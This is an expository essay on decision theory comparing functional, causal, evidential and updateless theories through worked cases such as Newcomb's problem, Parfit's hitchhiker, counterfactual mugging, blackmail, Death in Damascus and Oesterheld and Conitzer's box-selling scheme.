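FDT differs from causal decision theory in two ways, and *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* separates them. In a mechanised graph, each ordinary variable has a second variable attached, called its mechanism, which determines how the ordinary variable responds to its direct causes. A decision's mechanism is the agent's decision rule.

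Let D be the decision and R the rule behind it. In Newcomb's problem, R has an arrow to D and another to the mechanism that produces the prediction. The three main theories then use the same graph differently:

- An evidential agent conditions on D. Her decision is evidence about R, and R is evidence about the prediction, so she takes one box.
- A causal agent intervenes on D. This cuts the arrow from R to D, so her decision is no longer evidence about the prediction, and she takes both.
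- A functional agent intervenes on R. This changes her decision and the prediction together, so she takes one box.

The argument so far relies on physical causation, not logical dependence. The predictor examined the player's rule earlier, and that rule physically caused the prediction. An agent who takes causation to be purely physical would also one-box if she evaluated rules instead of decisions.

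In the twin case, by contrast, two programs have the same source code, and a compiler turns each copy into a working policy. If intervening on a program's policy means changing only the physical result of compiling its own copy, the twin's policy stays the same. If it means changing what that source code compiles into everywhere, the twin's policy changes too. The paper calls a model with the second kind of intervention logical-causal, and a program needs such a model to cooperate for the functional reason.

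These two distinctions, combined with the evidential alternative, yield six theories. FDT and the two theories marked "updateless" evaluate the rule without first conditioning on what the agent has observed. The other three evaluate the decision after conditioning.

| Theory | What the agent does in the graph | Newcomb's problem | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on D | One box | Cooperate |
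| CDT | Intervenes on D, physical model | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | Intervenes on D, logical model | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Conditions on R | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | Intervenes on R, physical model | One box | Defect |
| FDT | Intervenes on R, logical model | One box | Cooperate |

The fifth row shows that choosing a rule is enough for one-boxing but not for cooperating with a twin. A causal theorist would object that a player standing in front of the boxes can't physically change the rule she had when the predictor examined her. Updateless CDT evaluates an intervention that would have had to happen earlier, much like the binding in the precommitment test.

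The fourth row shows a different problem for FDT: nobody knows what experiment would show how the world would differ if a function had another output. Ordinary and updateless EDT need only observational data, and for CDT one could in principle assign acts to similar agents at random. The paper therefore suggests that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to disagree only about cases, such as the smoking lesion, that philosophers suspect are not well defined.

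## Choosing a policy before taking account of what one sees

Logical decision theories change what an agent supposes when she considers an option, but this doesn't settle how she should use evidence she already has. That question matters when someone predicts how she will respond to a particular observation, and she then makes that observation.

Decision theorists usually have the agent update her probabilities on what she has seen and then compare acts. An updateless agent instead compares policies, or rules for responding to observations, using the probabilities she had before she observed anything. Yudkowsky writes the choice in a form equivalent to this:

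π* = the policy π with the highest value of Σₒ P(Q = π ▷ o) × U(o)

Here Q is the agent's decision algorithm, and P(Q = π ▷ o) is the probability of outcome o on the logical supposition that Q outputs π. Once she has found π*, she performs the act it assigns to her actual observation.

An agent who chooses a policy before updating still responds to evidence, since a good policy often assigns different acts to different observations. But she doesn't use the evidence to rule out possibilities before comparing policies. Choosing this way is independent of the logical supposition: updateless versions of EDT and CDT do it without that supposition, while updateful FDT keeps the supposition but updates first.

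### The ride out of the desert

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a case in which an agent can do worse by updating on what she sees. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to him. He can't enforce the deal, but he detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000, and she attaches no value to keeping promises. Should she pay once she reaches the city?

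Evidential and causal agents both refuse to pay. The causal agent sees that paying now can't affect a rescue that has already happened. The evidential agent knows that she is safe, so refusing would be evidence only that the driver had misread her. Both can foresee while still in the desert that they will refuse, so neither can honestly promise to pay. The driver leaves such an agent behind 99% of the time, for an expected loss of $990,000. An agent who would pay faces a 1% chance of dying and otherwise pays $1,000, for an expected loss of $10,990.

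EDT and CDT disagree about Newcomb's problem because they differ in how they suppose that an act is performed, but they agree here because both first take it as given that the agent is in the city.

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists*, an online primer, compares the hitchhiker to a central bank that wants markets to believe it won't rescue reckless banks. When a large bank fails, a rescue looks far more convenient than a collapse, and the benefits of the earlier belief are in the past. Markets that foresee this won't believe the threat. (A real central bank also has a reputation to protect, which complicates the comparison.)

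Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem has the same structure. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if she predicts that the player, on seeing it there, will leave the $1,000 in the first. Evidential and causal agents who see the million take both boxes, because they can see that this gets them $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. But the predictor expects this, so they almost always find the second box empty.

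A functional agent leaves the $1,000. Let the predictor be 99% accurate, and let q be the probability that the agent would take both boxes if she found the second one empty. Yudkowsky and Soares have her compare two outputs of her function for the observation "full":

1. If the output is "one box", there is a 99% chance that the predictor foresaw it and she gets the million. There is a 1% chance that the box is empty, and then she gets $1,000 with probability q. The score is 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000q = 990,000 + 10q.
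2. If the output is "two boxes", there is a 1% chance that the predictor got it wrong and she gets $1,001,000. There is a 99% chance that the box is empty, and again she gets $1,000 with probability q. The score is 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000q = 10,010 + 990q.

One-boxing scores higher for every value of q. The correct value of q is 1, because leaving $1,000 next to an empty box gains her nothing. The scores are then 990,010 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing.

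The second score gives 99% of its weight to an empty box, although the agent is looking at a full one. She trusts her eyes, but she treats what she sees as depending on her function's output, and supposes that with a different output she would probably have seen something else.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that one-boxing here is equivalent to paying the driver. In both cases, someone provides a benefit worth $1,000,000 if and only if they predict that the agent will then give up $1,000. Yet many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to framing, since a hitchhiker who refused to pay would be betraying someone who saved her life. This framing effect is a reason to distrust both intuitions, including the one that favours their theory. Refusing to pay may not look so foolish if the agent cares nothing for gratitude or honesty.

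They also argue from the value of information. Economists generally hold that a rational agent never expects free information to make her worse off. But an evidential agent would pay not to see into the opaque box in the ordinary problem. In the transparent problem, she would also pay for a blindfold if the predictor based its prediction on what she would do while wearing it. A functional agent doesn't need the blindfold, because she already acts as she would have committed herself to act. An evidential theorist can reply that the economists' principle applies only when the facts don't depend on how one would respond to learning them, and here they do because of the predictor.

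### Wei Dai's updateless agent

According to *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai published the first version of UDT on the discussion site LessWrong on 13 August 2009. A textbook agent that receives an input rules out every world that conflicts with it and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Dai's program S instead keeps its original weights on all the worlds its preferences cover, and works out how its answer to the input would affect each of them. If its choice of answer makes no difference to a world, S can ignore that world when comparing answers.

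In ordinary problems, choosing a policy in advance gives the same result as updating. Dai shows this in *Towards a New Decision Theory* with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. The policy of stating the proportion of red balls remaining has the best average score over all the orders in which the balls could come out. That proportion is 1/2 on the first draw and 4/9 after one red ball, the same probabilities that Bayes's rule gives. The two methods can give different results when what happens in one possibility depends on what the agent would do in another.

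The 2009 version still picked an output for one input at a time. In 2010 Dai found a problem it couldn't solve. Someone copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. Both get $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same option.

Copy 1 considers what would happen if the program answered "A" to the input "1". If it assumes that the answer to "2" would be the same, every choice pays nothing. If it assumes that the answer to "2" would be different, A and B look equally good, so it may as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

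Dai's revision, UDT1.1, puts the input aside and compares complete policies:

| Answer to input "1" | Answer to input "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two policies tie for best. Both copies run the same program, so they break the tie in the same way, and each then looks up the answer for its own number. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the general rule. For every mapping f from inputs to outputs, the agent computes

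EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) × U(E)

where E runs over the possible histories of the worlds it cares about, and M(f, E) is the probability of history E if the agent implements f. It finds the best mapping f* once, without looking at any input, and afterwards answers each input X with f*(X).

Some of Dai's readers thought the revision unnecessary, because the program's unspecified "mathematical intuition" might connect the two inputs correctly. Others replied that this assumes the answer instead of deriving it. Either way, the solution depends on the copies being identical. Two differently built agents given the labels "spades" and "clubs" might not put them in the same order. Dai suspected that logical correlation alone would not produce good outcomes among agents with different code and different goals.

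### A coin that has already landed

In the transparent Newcomb problem, what the agent sees depends on what she would do. Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging, which he introduced in March 2009, removes this dependence. In Dai's version, a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, and the predictor asks for the $100.

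Causal and evidential agents refuse to pay, although the LessWrong reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that both would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand. Dai's agent starts with $100. If its policy is to pay on heads, it ends up with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050. The updateless agent therefore pays, since refusing would leave it with $100 either way.

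Paying can be the better policy even if the predictor is only slightly more accurate than chance. Suppose that an answer of "pay" raises by g the probability that the predictor expects payment. The policy of paying then gains 0.5 × 10,000 × g on average and costs 0.5 × 100, so it is worthwhile if g is above 0.01. If the predictor is equally accurate about payers and refusers, this requires an accuracy above 50.5%.

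This case shows that a logical supposition isn't always enough. In Yudkowsky's graph for the hitchhiker, the driver's decision depends on what the agent's procedure outputs in the city. Even an agent already in the city therefore concludes that she would have died in the desert if she had not chosen to pay, so timeless decision theory can recommend paying. The coin, however, doesn't depend on anything in the agent. Once she has conditioned on heads, supposing a different output doesn't change the result to tails, so a timeless agent who updates on the coin keeps her $100. To pay, she has to give weight to a possibility that she knows did not happen and that her decision never influenced.

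Forgetting creates a different problem for updating. In 1997, the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein described an absent-minded driver whose route home has two identical intersections. At either one, he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. Leaving the road at the first is worth 0 to him, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1.

Since he can't tell the intersections apart, his policy is a single number p, the probability of driving on. Its value is 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p², which is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. Now he arrives at an intersection. He always reaches the first, and he reaches the second with probability 2/3, so he puts the chance that this is the first at 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. Suppose he uses that figure to reconsider p for both intersections. He then maximises

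3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

and gets p = 1/3. But a driver who always follows p = 1/3 averages only 1. He has learned nothing he didn't expect, and has changed to a worse policy.

Yudkowsky cites this problem as a rough example of why choosing a policy is useful, because the way observations correlate with the relevant facts can depend on the policy. The figure of 3/5 was correct only for a driver with p = 2/3, but the driver kept using it while varying p. An updateless driver chooses 2/3 in advance and has no reason to reconsider.

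The driver can also update and get the right answer if he supposes that his act changes only what he does at the intersection he is at, which, as Robert Aumann and two colleagues pointed out in 1997, is all he controls. If he keeps p at 2/3 for the other intersection, driving on is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5, and leaving is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon his plan. The absent-minded driver is therefore weaker support for updatelessness than counterfactual mugging, where an agent who updates on the coin has no comparable way to justify paying.

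### Blackmail by a fallible predictor

In the mechanical blackmail problem of Soares and Fallenstein, paying prevents the harm, whereas in XOR blackmail it has no effect on the termites. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 if it came out. She can start a program that will publish it unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

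Once the letter arrives, evidential and causal agents compare losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, and pay. A functional agent refuses because she reasons that if her function outputs "refuse" for the input "letter", a good predictor will not have sent the letter.

With a fallible blackmailer, the answer depends on the error rate. Let e be the probability that the blackmailer threatens an agent who would refuse. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent who would pay always receives the letter and loses $1,000. An agent who would refuse receives it with probability e and then loses $1,000,000. The two policies break even when

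e × 1,000,000 = 1,000, or e = 0.1%

At an error rate of 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average, so the functional agent refuses. In general, she refuses whenever the error rate is below the demand divided by the damage. Yudkowsky and Soares write that she pays at "0.011%", but this is a slip, since refusing would then cost only $110 on average. They presumably meant 0.11%, where it costs $1,100.

She also refuses when she knows that the letter was sent because of a mistaken prediction, and so loses $1,000,000 when she could have lost $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this because agents who would refuse do better on average.

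Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* gives a more striking example of this drawback. A blackmail victim can avoid ruin by paying $1 once. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and the victim is certain that nothing like this will ever happen to her again, so refusing would not deter anyone. Schwarz thinks she would be insane not to pay. People who refuse are rarely blackmailed, but he considers this irrelevant to someone who already has been.

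One commenter replied that a functional agent does pay if the demand is small enough compared with the error rate. The break-even formula supports this. If ruin costs her $1,000,000, she pays the $1 whenever the blackmailer wrongly threatens more than one refuser in a million. But Schwarz can restore his objection by making the blackmailer more accurate. If the error rate is one in ten million, refusing costs ten cents on average and paying costs $1, so the functional agent refuses and is ruined.

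Another reply, which Schwarz discusses in the comments, is that the agent reading the letter can't assume she is real. She may be the version of herself that the blackmailer is imagining to make the prediction, in which case refusing prevents the threat. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. The reply is most plausible if the blackmailer runs a simulation so detailed that the simulated person can't tell the difference. An agent who updates could then refuse too, because she would be uncertain whether she was real or simulated.

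Schwarz also objects to describing FDT as a theory of what would happen if the agent refused. She can refuse only if she has received the letter, but FDT scores refusal mainly by a scenario in which nobody threatens her and she refuses nothing. He recommends that Yudkowsky and Soares drop the claim about what would happen if she did the act, and speak only of supposing that FDT has a certain output. That would make the theory clearer, but it would also show how different its question is from the one people normally ask when they choose.

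### The bomb in the left-hand box

The philosopher William MacAskill proposed the best-known objection of this type. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in the left box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take the right one. She left a note explaining that she did predict this. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. The agent is the last person in the universe, so the choice can't affect anyone else.

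Under FDT, she should take the left-hand box. An agent with that policy dies only if the predictor makes a mistake, whereas an agent with the opposite policy almost always pays $100. If she values her life at $1,000,000, her expected loss from the risk of death is a billionth of a billionth of a dollar. The right-hand policy is better only if she values her life at more than 100 trillion trillion dollars.

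Defenders of FDT reply that the story describes only the one case in a trillion trillion where the policy does badly, and omits all the cases where it saves $100. MacAskill's side can answer that the agent knows she is in that one case. Defenders respond that the hitchhiker also knows she is already in the city, and that she should still pay.

The two cases have the same form if one weighs outcomes by their earlier probabilities. But the hitchhiker who pays gives back a small part of a benefit she has received, while the agent who takes the box with the bomb gives up her life for a $100 saving she would have made in circumstances that never arose. A person who would pay the driver and also take the right-hand box needs a principle that separates the cases, and the updateless formula doesn't contain one.

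The example doesn't depend on its tiny error rate, which makes the agent far more likely to have misread the note than to have encountered a mistake by the predictor. If she values her life at $10 million, FDT favours the left-hand box at any error rate below one in 100,000, so it still recommends that box when the predictor is wrong once in a million times.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes keeping the recommendations but explaining them as something like cooperation with one's past self. An agent can then grant that paying the mugger makes her poorer, and pay anyway because her earlier self would have wanted it. This explanation may be easier to accept, but it needs a reason why the agent should defer to her earlier self, especially when that earlier self never had the chance to make a plan.

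### When both sides choose policies

Refusing blackmail works as a policy because the blackmailer adapts to it. If both parties choose policies, each wants the other to adapt.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. In the standard analysis, with offers in whole dollars, the proposer offers $1 and the responder accepts, since $1 is better than nothing. But suppose the proposer follows causal decision theory and knows for certain that the responder follows a logical decision theory. The responder can then adopt the policy of rejecting anything below $9. The proposer treats this policy as a fixed fact and offers $9, because keeping $1 is better than getting nothing.

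Two logical agents can't both do this. If each insists on $9, both get nothing. Arbital reports that nobody has proved a solution for this case, but describes an informal suggestion by Yudkowsky. Suppose the responder thinks that an even split is fair. If she accepts every low offer, proposers will make low offers. If she rejects every offer below $5, she and a proposer who thinks $4.99 is fair will both get nothing. So she accepts an offer of q dollars, where q is less than 5, with probability

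p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01

She accepts an offer of $4 about 83% of the time. The proposer then expects 0.83 × $6 = $4.98, and she expects 0.83 × $4 = $3.32. She accepts an offer of $3 about 71% of the time, so the proposer expects about $4.97. If the exponent were exactly 1, the proposer would expect $5 whatever he offered. The extra 0.01 makes every unfair offer slightly worse for him than a fair one. Small disagreements about fairness then cost both players a little instead of the whole $10.

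The same method applies to a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player $2 a round, mutual defection pays each $1, and a lone defector gets $3 while the other player gets nothing. A logical agent can announce that she will cooperate in only two rounds out of three, and will defect for good if her opponent ever defects. A causal opponent accepts because cooperating earns him $4 every three rounds, instead of $3 from mutual defection, and she gets $7. If a logical opponent thinks that $6 each is fair, he can accept her demand with 74% probability and otherwise always defect. That reduces her expected total to $5.96, so she gains nothing by asking for $7.

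The suggestion wastes money whenever the players disagree, since some rejections must really happen. It also takes the fair split as given. It protects a player who already has a view about what is fair, but does not show that the other player should share that view. Arbital mentions the Shapley value, a standard formula for dividing joint gains, but concedes that it may be impossible to derive a notion of fairness from the decision theory.

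### Later doubts about not updating

Dai himself became less confident in UDT, and in 2023 he wrote that he was unsure whether it was on the right track. He thought its supporters should have presented the work as evidence that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realised, instead of as a clear advance.

One of his worries is about selfish values. UDT's utility function ranks whole histories of the world, so it can't represent a preference such as "I want the money to go to me, whichever copy I am". People seem to have such preferences. Someone about to be copied might want the copies to share everything equally, but afterwards each copy may want more for itself. UDT avoids this conflict by assuming that the agent has no such values, so it gives no guidance to people who have them.

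Another worry arises if the mugger uses the parity of some distant digit of π instead of a coin. An agent who has calculated the digit pays only if she chooses as if she hadn't calculated it. But she needs some mathematics to evaluate policies at all, so it is unclear how much of what she has worked out she should set aside.

The problem gets worse when agents bargain. Each may gain by committing to a demand before working out what the others will do, since an agent who foresees another's commitment has a reason to give in to it. Theorists call this a commitment race. Agents in such a race have an incentive to think less before they commit, and they can end up with incompatible demands.

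Martín Soto, who worked with Abram Demski on a formal version of updatelessness for mathematical facts, ran into commitment races and several of Dai's other problems. He has argued that updatelessness involves a trade-off, because an agent who fixes her policy early is harder to manipulate through what she later learns but knows less when she fixes it. If her early probabilities are poor, she will follow a bad plan even after she has the evidence to see that it is bad. This drawback does not appear in the literature's worked cases because they stipulate the correct probabilities from the start.

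A recent programming experiment has the same limitation. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small agent that chooses among policies and tested it on Newcomb's problem. An infra-Bayesian agent can't settle on a single probability distribution, so it keeps a set of them and chooses the policy whose worst expected result across the set is best.

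When the agent makes an observation, it adds the expected value of the possibilities it has ruled out to a running total, so that its later choices stay consistent with the plan it would have made at the start. This lets it update while still taking account of what would have happened otherwise, which an agent must do to pay in counterfactual mugging.

In the experiment, the transparent box held $1 and the opaque box held $10 or nothing. The agent chose a probability p of one-boxing. A predictor with accuracy α, between 0.5 and 1, read that policy and predicted one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The best policy switches from always two-boxing to always one-boxing at α = 0.55. As in the original problem, this threshold is one half plus the small prize divided by twice the large one. In results averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the better policy both below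 and above the threshold.

Aryal and colleagues present this as an advantage over causal agents, which take both boxes at every level of accuracy. But they gave their agent the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. It also made no observation before choosing, so the problem didn't test the special updating rule. The program one-boxed because its designers programmed it to score policies and to treat the prediction as dependent on the policy. The experiment confirms that a working program can choose this way, but it doesn't establish whether an agent could discover that dependence itself, or whether it should stick to its policy after seeing what is in the box.

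## Whether causal reasoning can settle on a choice and value it correctly

A deliberating agent can notice which option she is leaning towards, which gives her evidence about herself. In Newcomb's problem this evidence makes no difference to a causal agent, who prefers to take both boxes whatever she expects to do. In other problems, leaning towards one option gives her a reason to prefer another, which is called decision instability.

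The standard example is Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper adapted in 1978 from an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then tells the man that he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo and finds Death waiting there. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Death writes his appointments in advance, using perfect predictions of where people will be. The agent dies if she is in the city Death has written down and survives otherwise. Survival is worth $1,000,000 to her, and fleeing costs $1,000.

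| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| She stays | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| She flees | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

Let s be her confidence that she will stay. Since Death predicts perfectly, s is also her confidence that he will be in Damascus. Her choice has no effect on the book, so a causal agent uses the same s for both options:

Stay: (1 − s) × 1,000,000

Flee: s × 1,000,000 − 1,000

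Suppose she starts out 90% confident that she will stay. Staying then scores 100,000 and fleeing 899,000, so she decides to flee. But once she notices this decision, she expects Death to be in Aleppo. If s, her confidence that she will stay, is now 10%, staying scores 900,000 and fleeing 99,000, so she decides to stay, and the cycle repeats.

The two scores are equal when 2,000,000s = 1,001,000, or s = 50.05%. Each option is then worth $499,500 to her. (The accuracy threshold in Newcomb's problem is the same figure.)

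### Deliberating until nothing changes

Frank Arntzenius in 2008 and James Joyce in 2012 argued that a causal agent should reach this balance point before she acts. Both relied on Brian Skyrms's 1990 model of deliberation. In Joyce's version, as Soares and Levinstein explain it, the agent considers herself rational, so when her calculation favours fleeing, she should become more confident that she will flee, and therefore that Death is in Aleppo. Her first calculation left out this freely available information, so she shouldn't act on the result yet. She revises her probabilities, recalculates and repeats. If her confidence shifts gradually towards whichever option looks better, she reaches an equilibrium where recalculating changes nothing.

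This can change a choice even when the stakes are low. In an example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a player picks one of three boxes. The transparent box always holds £100. If a demon predicted that she would take the red box, the red box holds £120 and the green box £130. If it predicted green, the red box holds £90 and the green box £70. If it predicted transparent, all three hold £100. A player who thinks the three predictions equally likely values the red box at £103.33 and each of the others at £100. But if she settles on red, she should expect £130 in the green box. With a perfectly accurate demon, deliberation from this starting point ends when she is two-thirds confident of taking red and one-third confident of taking green, and values both at £110.

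The equilibrium determines what she should believe about her choice, but Joyce and Arntzenius differ on what she should then do. Joyce permits her to choose any of the tied acts or to let a coin of any bias decide. Arntzenius thinks that CDT ultimately determines only what she should believe, not which act is rational. Soares and Levinstein assume that she uses a mental coin whose bias matches her beliefs. They argue that if she regularly expected to stay 50.05% of the time but stayed 90% of the time, her beliefs about herself would be badly calibrated.

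Death can predict the mental coin even though she can't, so she dies whether she stays or leaves, and almost half the time she has also spent $1,000 on leaving. Yudkowsky adds that the coin may not end her deliberation. Once it comes up "stay", she knows where Death will be and has a new reason to leave.

Gibbard and Harper accepted that no choice in this case can look right afterwards. If the man dies in Aleppo, he would have lived by staying in Damascus, and if he dies in Damascus, he would have lived by fleeing. On their view, any reason to expect one choice is a reason to make the other, so the instability comes from his predicament. This explains the cycle, but it is a less convincing reason to treat the two options as equally good, because the agent knows that neither city will save her and that one of them costs $1,000 to reach.

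### The value of the act she selects

To calculate expected utility, an agent supposes what would happen if she performed each available act. She can check only the supposition about the act she does perform against what happens, and Yudkowsky argues that CDT often gets even that one wrong.

Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem is never wrong, that two-thirds of players one-box, and that a causal agent who doesn't yet know her own decision therefore assigns a probability of 2/3 to the million being in the box. She values two-boxing at about $667,667, takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Her overestimate doesn't affect her choice here, but Yudkowsky's four-button example changes the payoffs so that this kind of mistake does affect the choice.

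Here the player owes 50% tax on her winnings unless she pays a $900 fee. She presses one of four buttons to choose both how many boxes to take and whether to pay the fee. The last column gives the causal scores, again assuming a 2/3 probability that the opaque box is full.

| Button | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted | Causal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| W: both boxes, no fee | $500,500 | $500 | $333,833 |
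| X: opaque box, no fee | $500,000 | $0 | $333,333 |
| Y: both boxes, fee | $1,000,100 | $100 | $666,767 |
| Z: opaque box, fee | $999,100 | −$900 | $665,767 |

She presses Y. The predictor foresaw two-boxing, so she gets $100, when W would have given her $500. She can't blame this on a game that favours one-boxers, since W also takes both boxes. (A logical agent presses Z and gets $999,100.)

A causal decision theorist can reply that she should have updated on her leanings before choosing. At any given fee, both of the buttons that looked best to a causal agent take two boxes, so she could have worked out that the opaque box was empty. Y beats W only if she gives the million a probability above 0.08%. After updating, she presses W, correctly expects $500, and has no reason to change her mind. So the example counts only against a causal agent who acts on her first calculation. It also requires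 an extremely reliable predictor. If the predictor were right 99% of the time, Y would be worth $10,100 to a two-boxer and W only $5,500.

Yudkowsky accepts that updating helps in cases like this, but points out that it leads to the cycle in Death in Damascus. Randomising stops the cycle, but the agent then misvalues her options again. In equilibrium she values each city at $499,500, although staying will get her nothing and fleeing will cost her $1,000.

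A causal theorist can answer that the score is meant only to rank the agent's options, not to forecast what will happen. If someone asks the agent for a forecast, she answers that she will die. The score ranks her options by comparing them within each possible state of the world, so an error that adds the same amount to every option doesn't change the ranking.

That defence fails when the payoffs of her options depend differently on whether she survives. Yudkowsky imagines a $1 ticket that pays $10 if she lives, which she can buy as part of her choice of city. In equilibrium she acts as if she had about an even chance of survival, so she values the ticket at about $5, buys it, and always loses her dollar.

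### A coin for sale

Arif Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" (2014) makes fleeing free and adds a chance to escape that the agent refuses. A merchant offers her a truly random coin for $1, which will send her to Aleppo or keep her in Damascus. Death can foresee whether she buys the coin but not how it will land, so she has a 50% chance of living if she buys it and is certain to die if she doesn't.

A causal agent never prefers the coin. Since she treats Death's location as fixed, she values the coin at the average of the values of staying and fleeing, minus a dollar, which is always less than the larger of the two. If she thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, staying and fleeing are each worth $500,000 to her and the coin is worth $499,999. Yudkowsky and Soares call this behaviour "wildly irrational", and Soares and Levinstein doubt that even committed causal theorists would turn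 the coin down.

In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu defends declining to buy the coin. He argues that the story is incomplete until someone explains how Death can predict every other choice but not this coin, and that the intuition in favour of buying is much less secure once one considers possible explanations. If so, a causal theorist might reasonably accept the odd verdict against buying.

She could also appeal to a friend who has seen Death's book, as two-boxers do with the friend who has seen inside the opaque box. The friend would never advise her to buy the coin, since the friend could name the safe city instead. But the player in Newcomb's problem knows in advance what the friend would advise, while she doesn't know which city her friend would name. Knowing that one of the cities is safe doesn't help someone who expects to choose the other one.

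### An offer that costs the buyer money

Two-boxers often explain their small winnings by saying that the predictor gave them poor options. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which the buyer could have kept all her money by doing nothing. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Both believe the seller's predictions are 75% accurate, and the seller can predict any randomising device the buyer has.

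The causal buyer's reasoning runs as follows:

1. Let p₁ and p₂ be her probabilities that the seller predicted she would buy the first or the second box, and p₀ her probability that the seller predicted neither. They add up to 1.
2. The first box contains money unless the seller predicted that she would buy it, so the probability that it is full is p₀ + p₂. For the second box it is p₀ + p₁.
3. Together these come to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1. At least one box therefore has a probability of 1/2 or more of being full.
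4. That box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so she buys it.

But the seller predicts her purchase 75% of the time, so the box she buys is full only 25% of the time. On average she gets 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. Once she has paid, she agrees with that figure. Evidential and logical agents buy nothing.

The scheme works even if the seller predicts only slightly better than chance. If she is right 51% of the time, she can put $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3. The causal buyer then expects to gain at least a cent but loses about a cent on average. People are somewhat predictable even when they are trying not to be. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

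Updating on her leanings doesn't prevent the buyer's loss. If she expects to buy the first box, she prefers the second, and vice versa. If she expects to buy nothing, she thinks both boxes are probably full and wants to buy one. In equilibrium she is equally inclined towards each box and still expects to gain 50 cents. That expectation would be correct if she chose by tossing a coin that the seller couldn't predict. But the seller could watch for coin tosses and empty both boxes whenever one occurs. A causal buyer would then not toss a coin, so she would face the original loss again.

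Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier stage to turn the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, the seller lets the buyer pay 20 cents to cancel Tuesday's offer. A causal buyer knows that she would otherwise buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so she pays the 20 cents, although she could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

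Causal theorists can object that this adds a further decision. They can repeat Weirich's reply to Ahmed's bets on the prediction, that a standard for single choices need not cover a sequence of them. They already accept that in Newcomb's problem an agent would pay to bind herself to taking one box before the prediction, and would take both boxes afterwards. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the prediction explains that change, because the agent loses her influence over the box's contents once the prediction is made. Nothing similar happens between Monday and Tuesday, so the buyer is just treating her present choice differently from her future ones.

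The objection is reasonable. Even an evidential agent would pay on Monday if she knew that she would reason causally on Tuesday, so the payment itself isn't the mistake. But the objection doesn't apply to the original offer, which involves only one decision, or to Ahmed's coin and the survival ticket, which add options to a decision without adding another decision.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also mention a repair that keeps two-boxing. Like an infra-Bayesian agent, the buyer could judge each option by its worst case across several sets of probabilities. In the worst case for each box, that box is likely to be empty, so she buys neither. In Newcomb's problem she still takes both boxes, because taking both dominates.

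### Comparing options with a benchmark

Andy Egan's 2007 counterexamples led to a different repair. In his Psychopath Button case, pressing a button would kill all psychopaths. The agent would like that, unless she is one herself, and she is almost certain that only a psychopath would press it. Wedgwood's *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem* initially sets the value of pressing at 10 if she isn't a psychopath and −90 if she is, and the value of not pressing at 0. If p is her probability of being a psychopath, the causal score for pressing is 10 − 100p, so she presses if p is below 10%. Egan and Wedgwood think this is plainly the wrong choice, since once she presses, she should be sure that she has killed herself.

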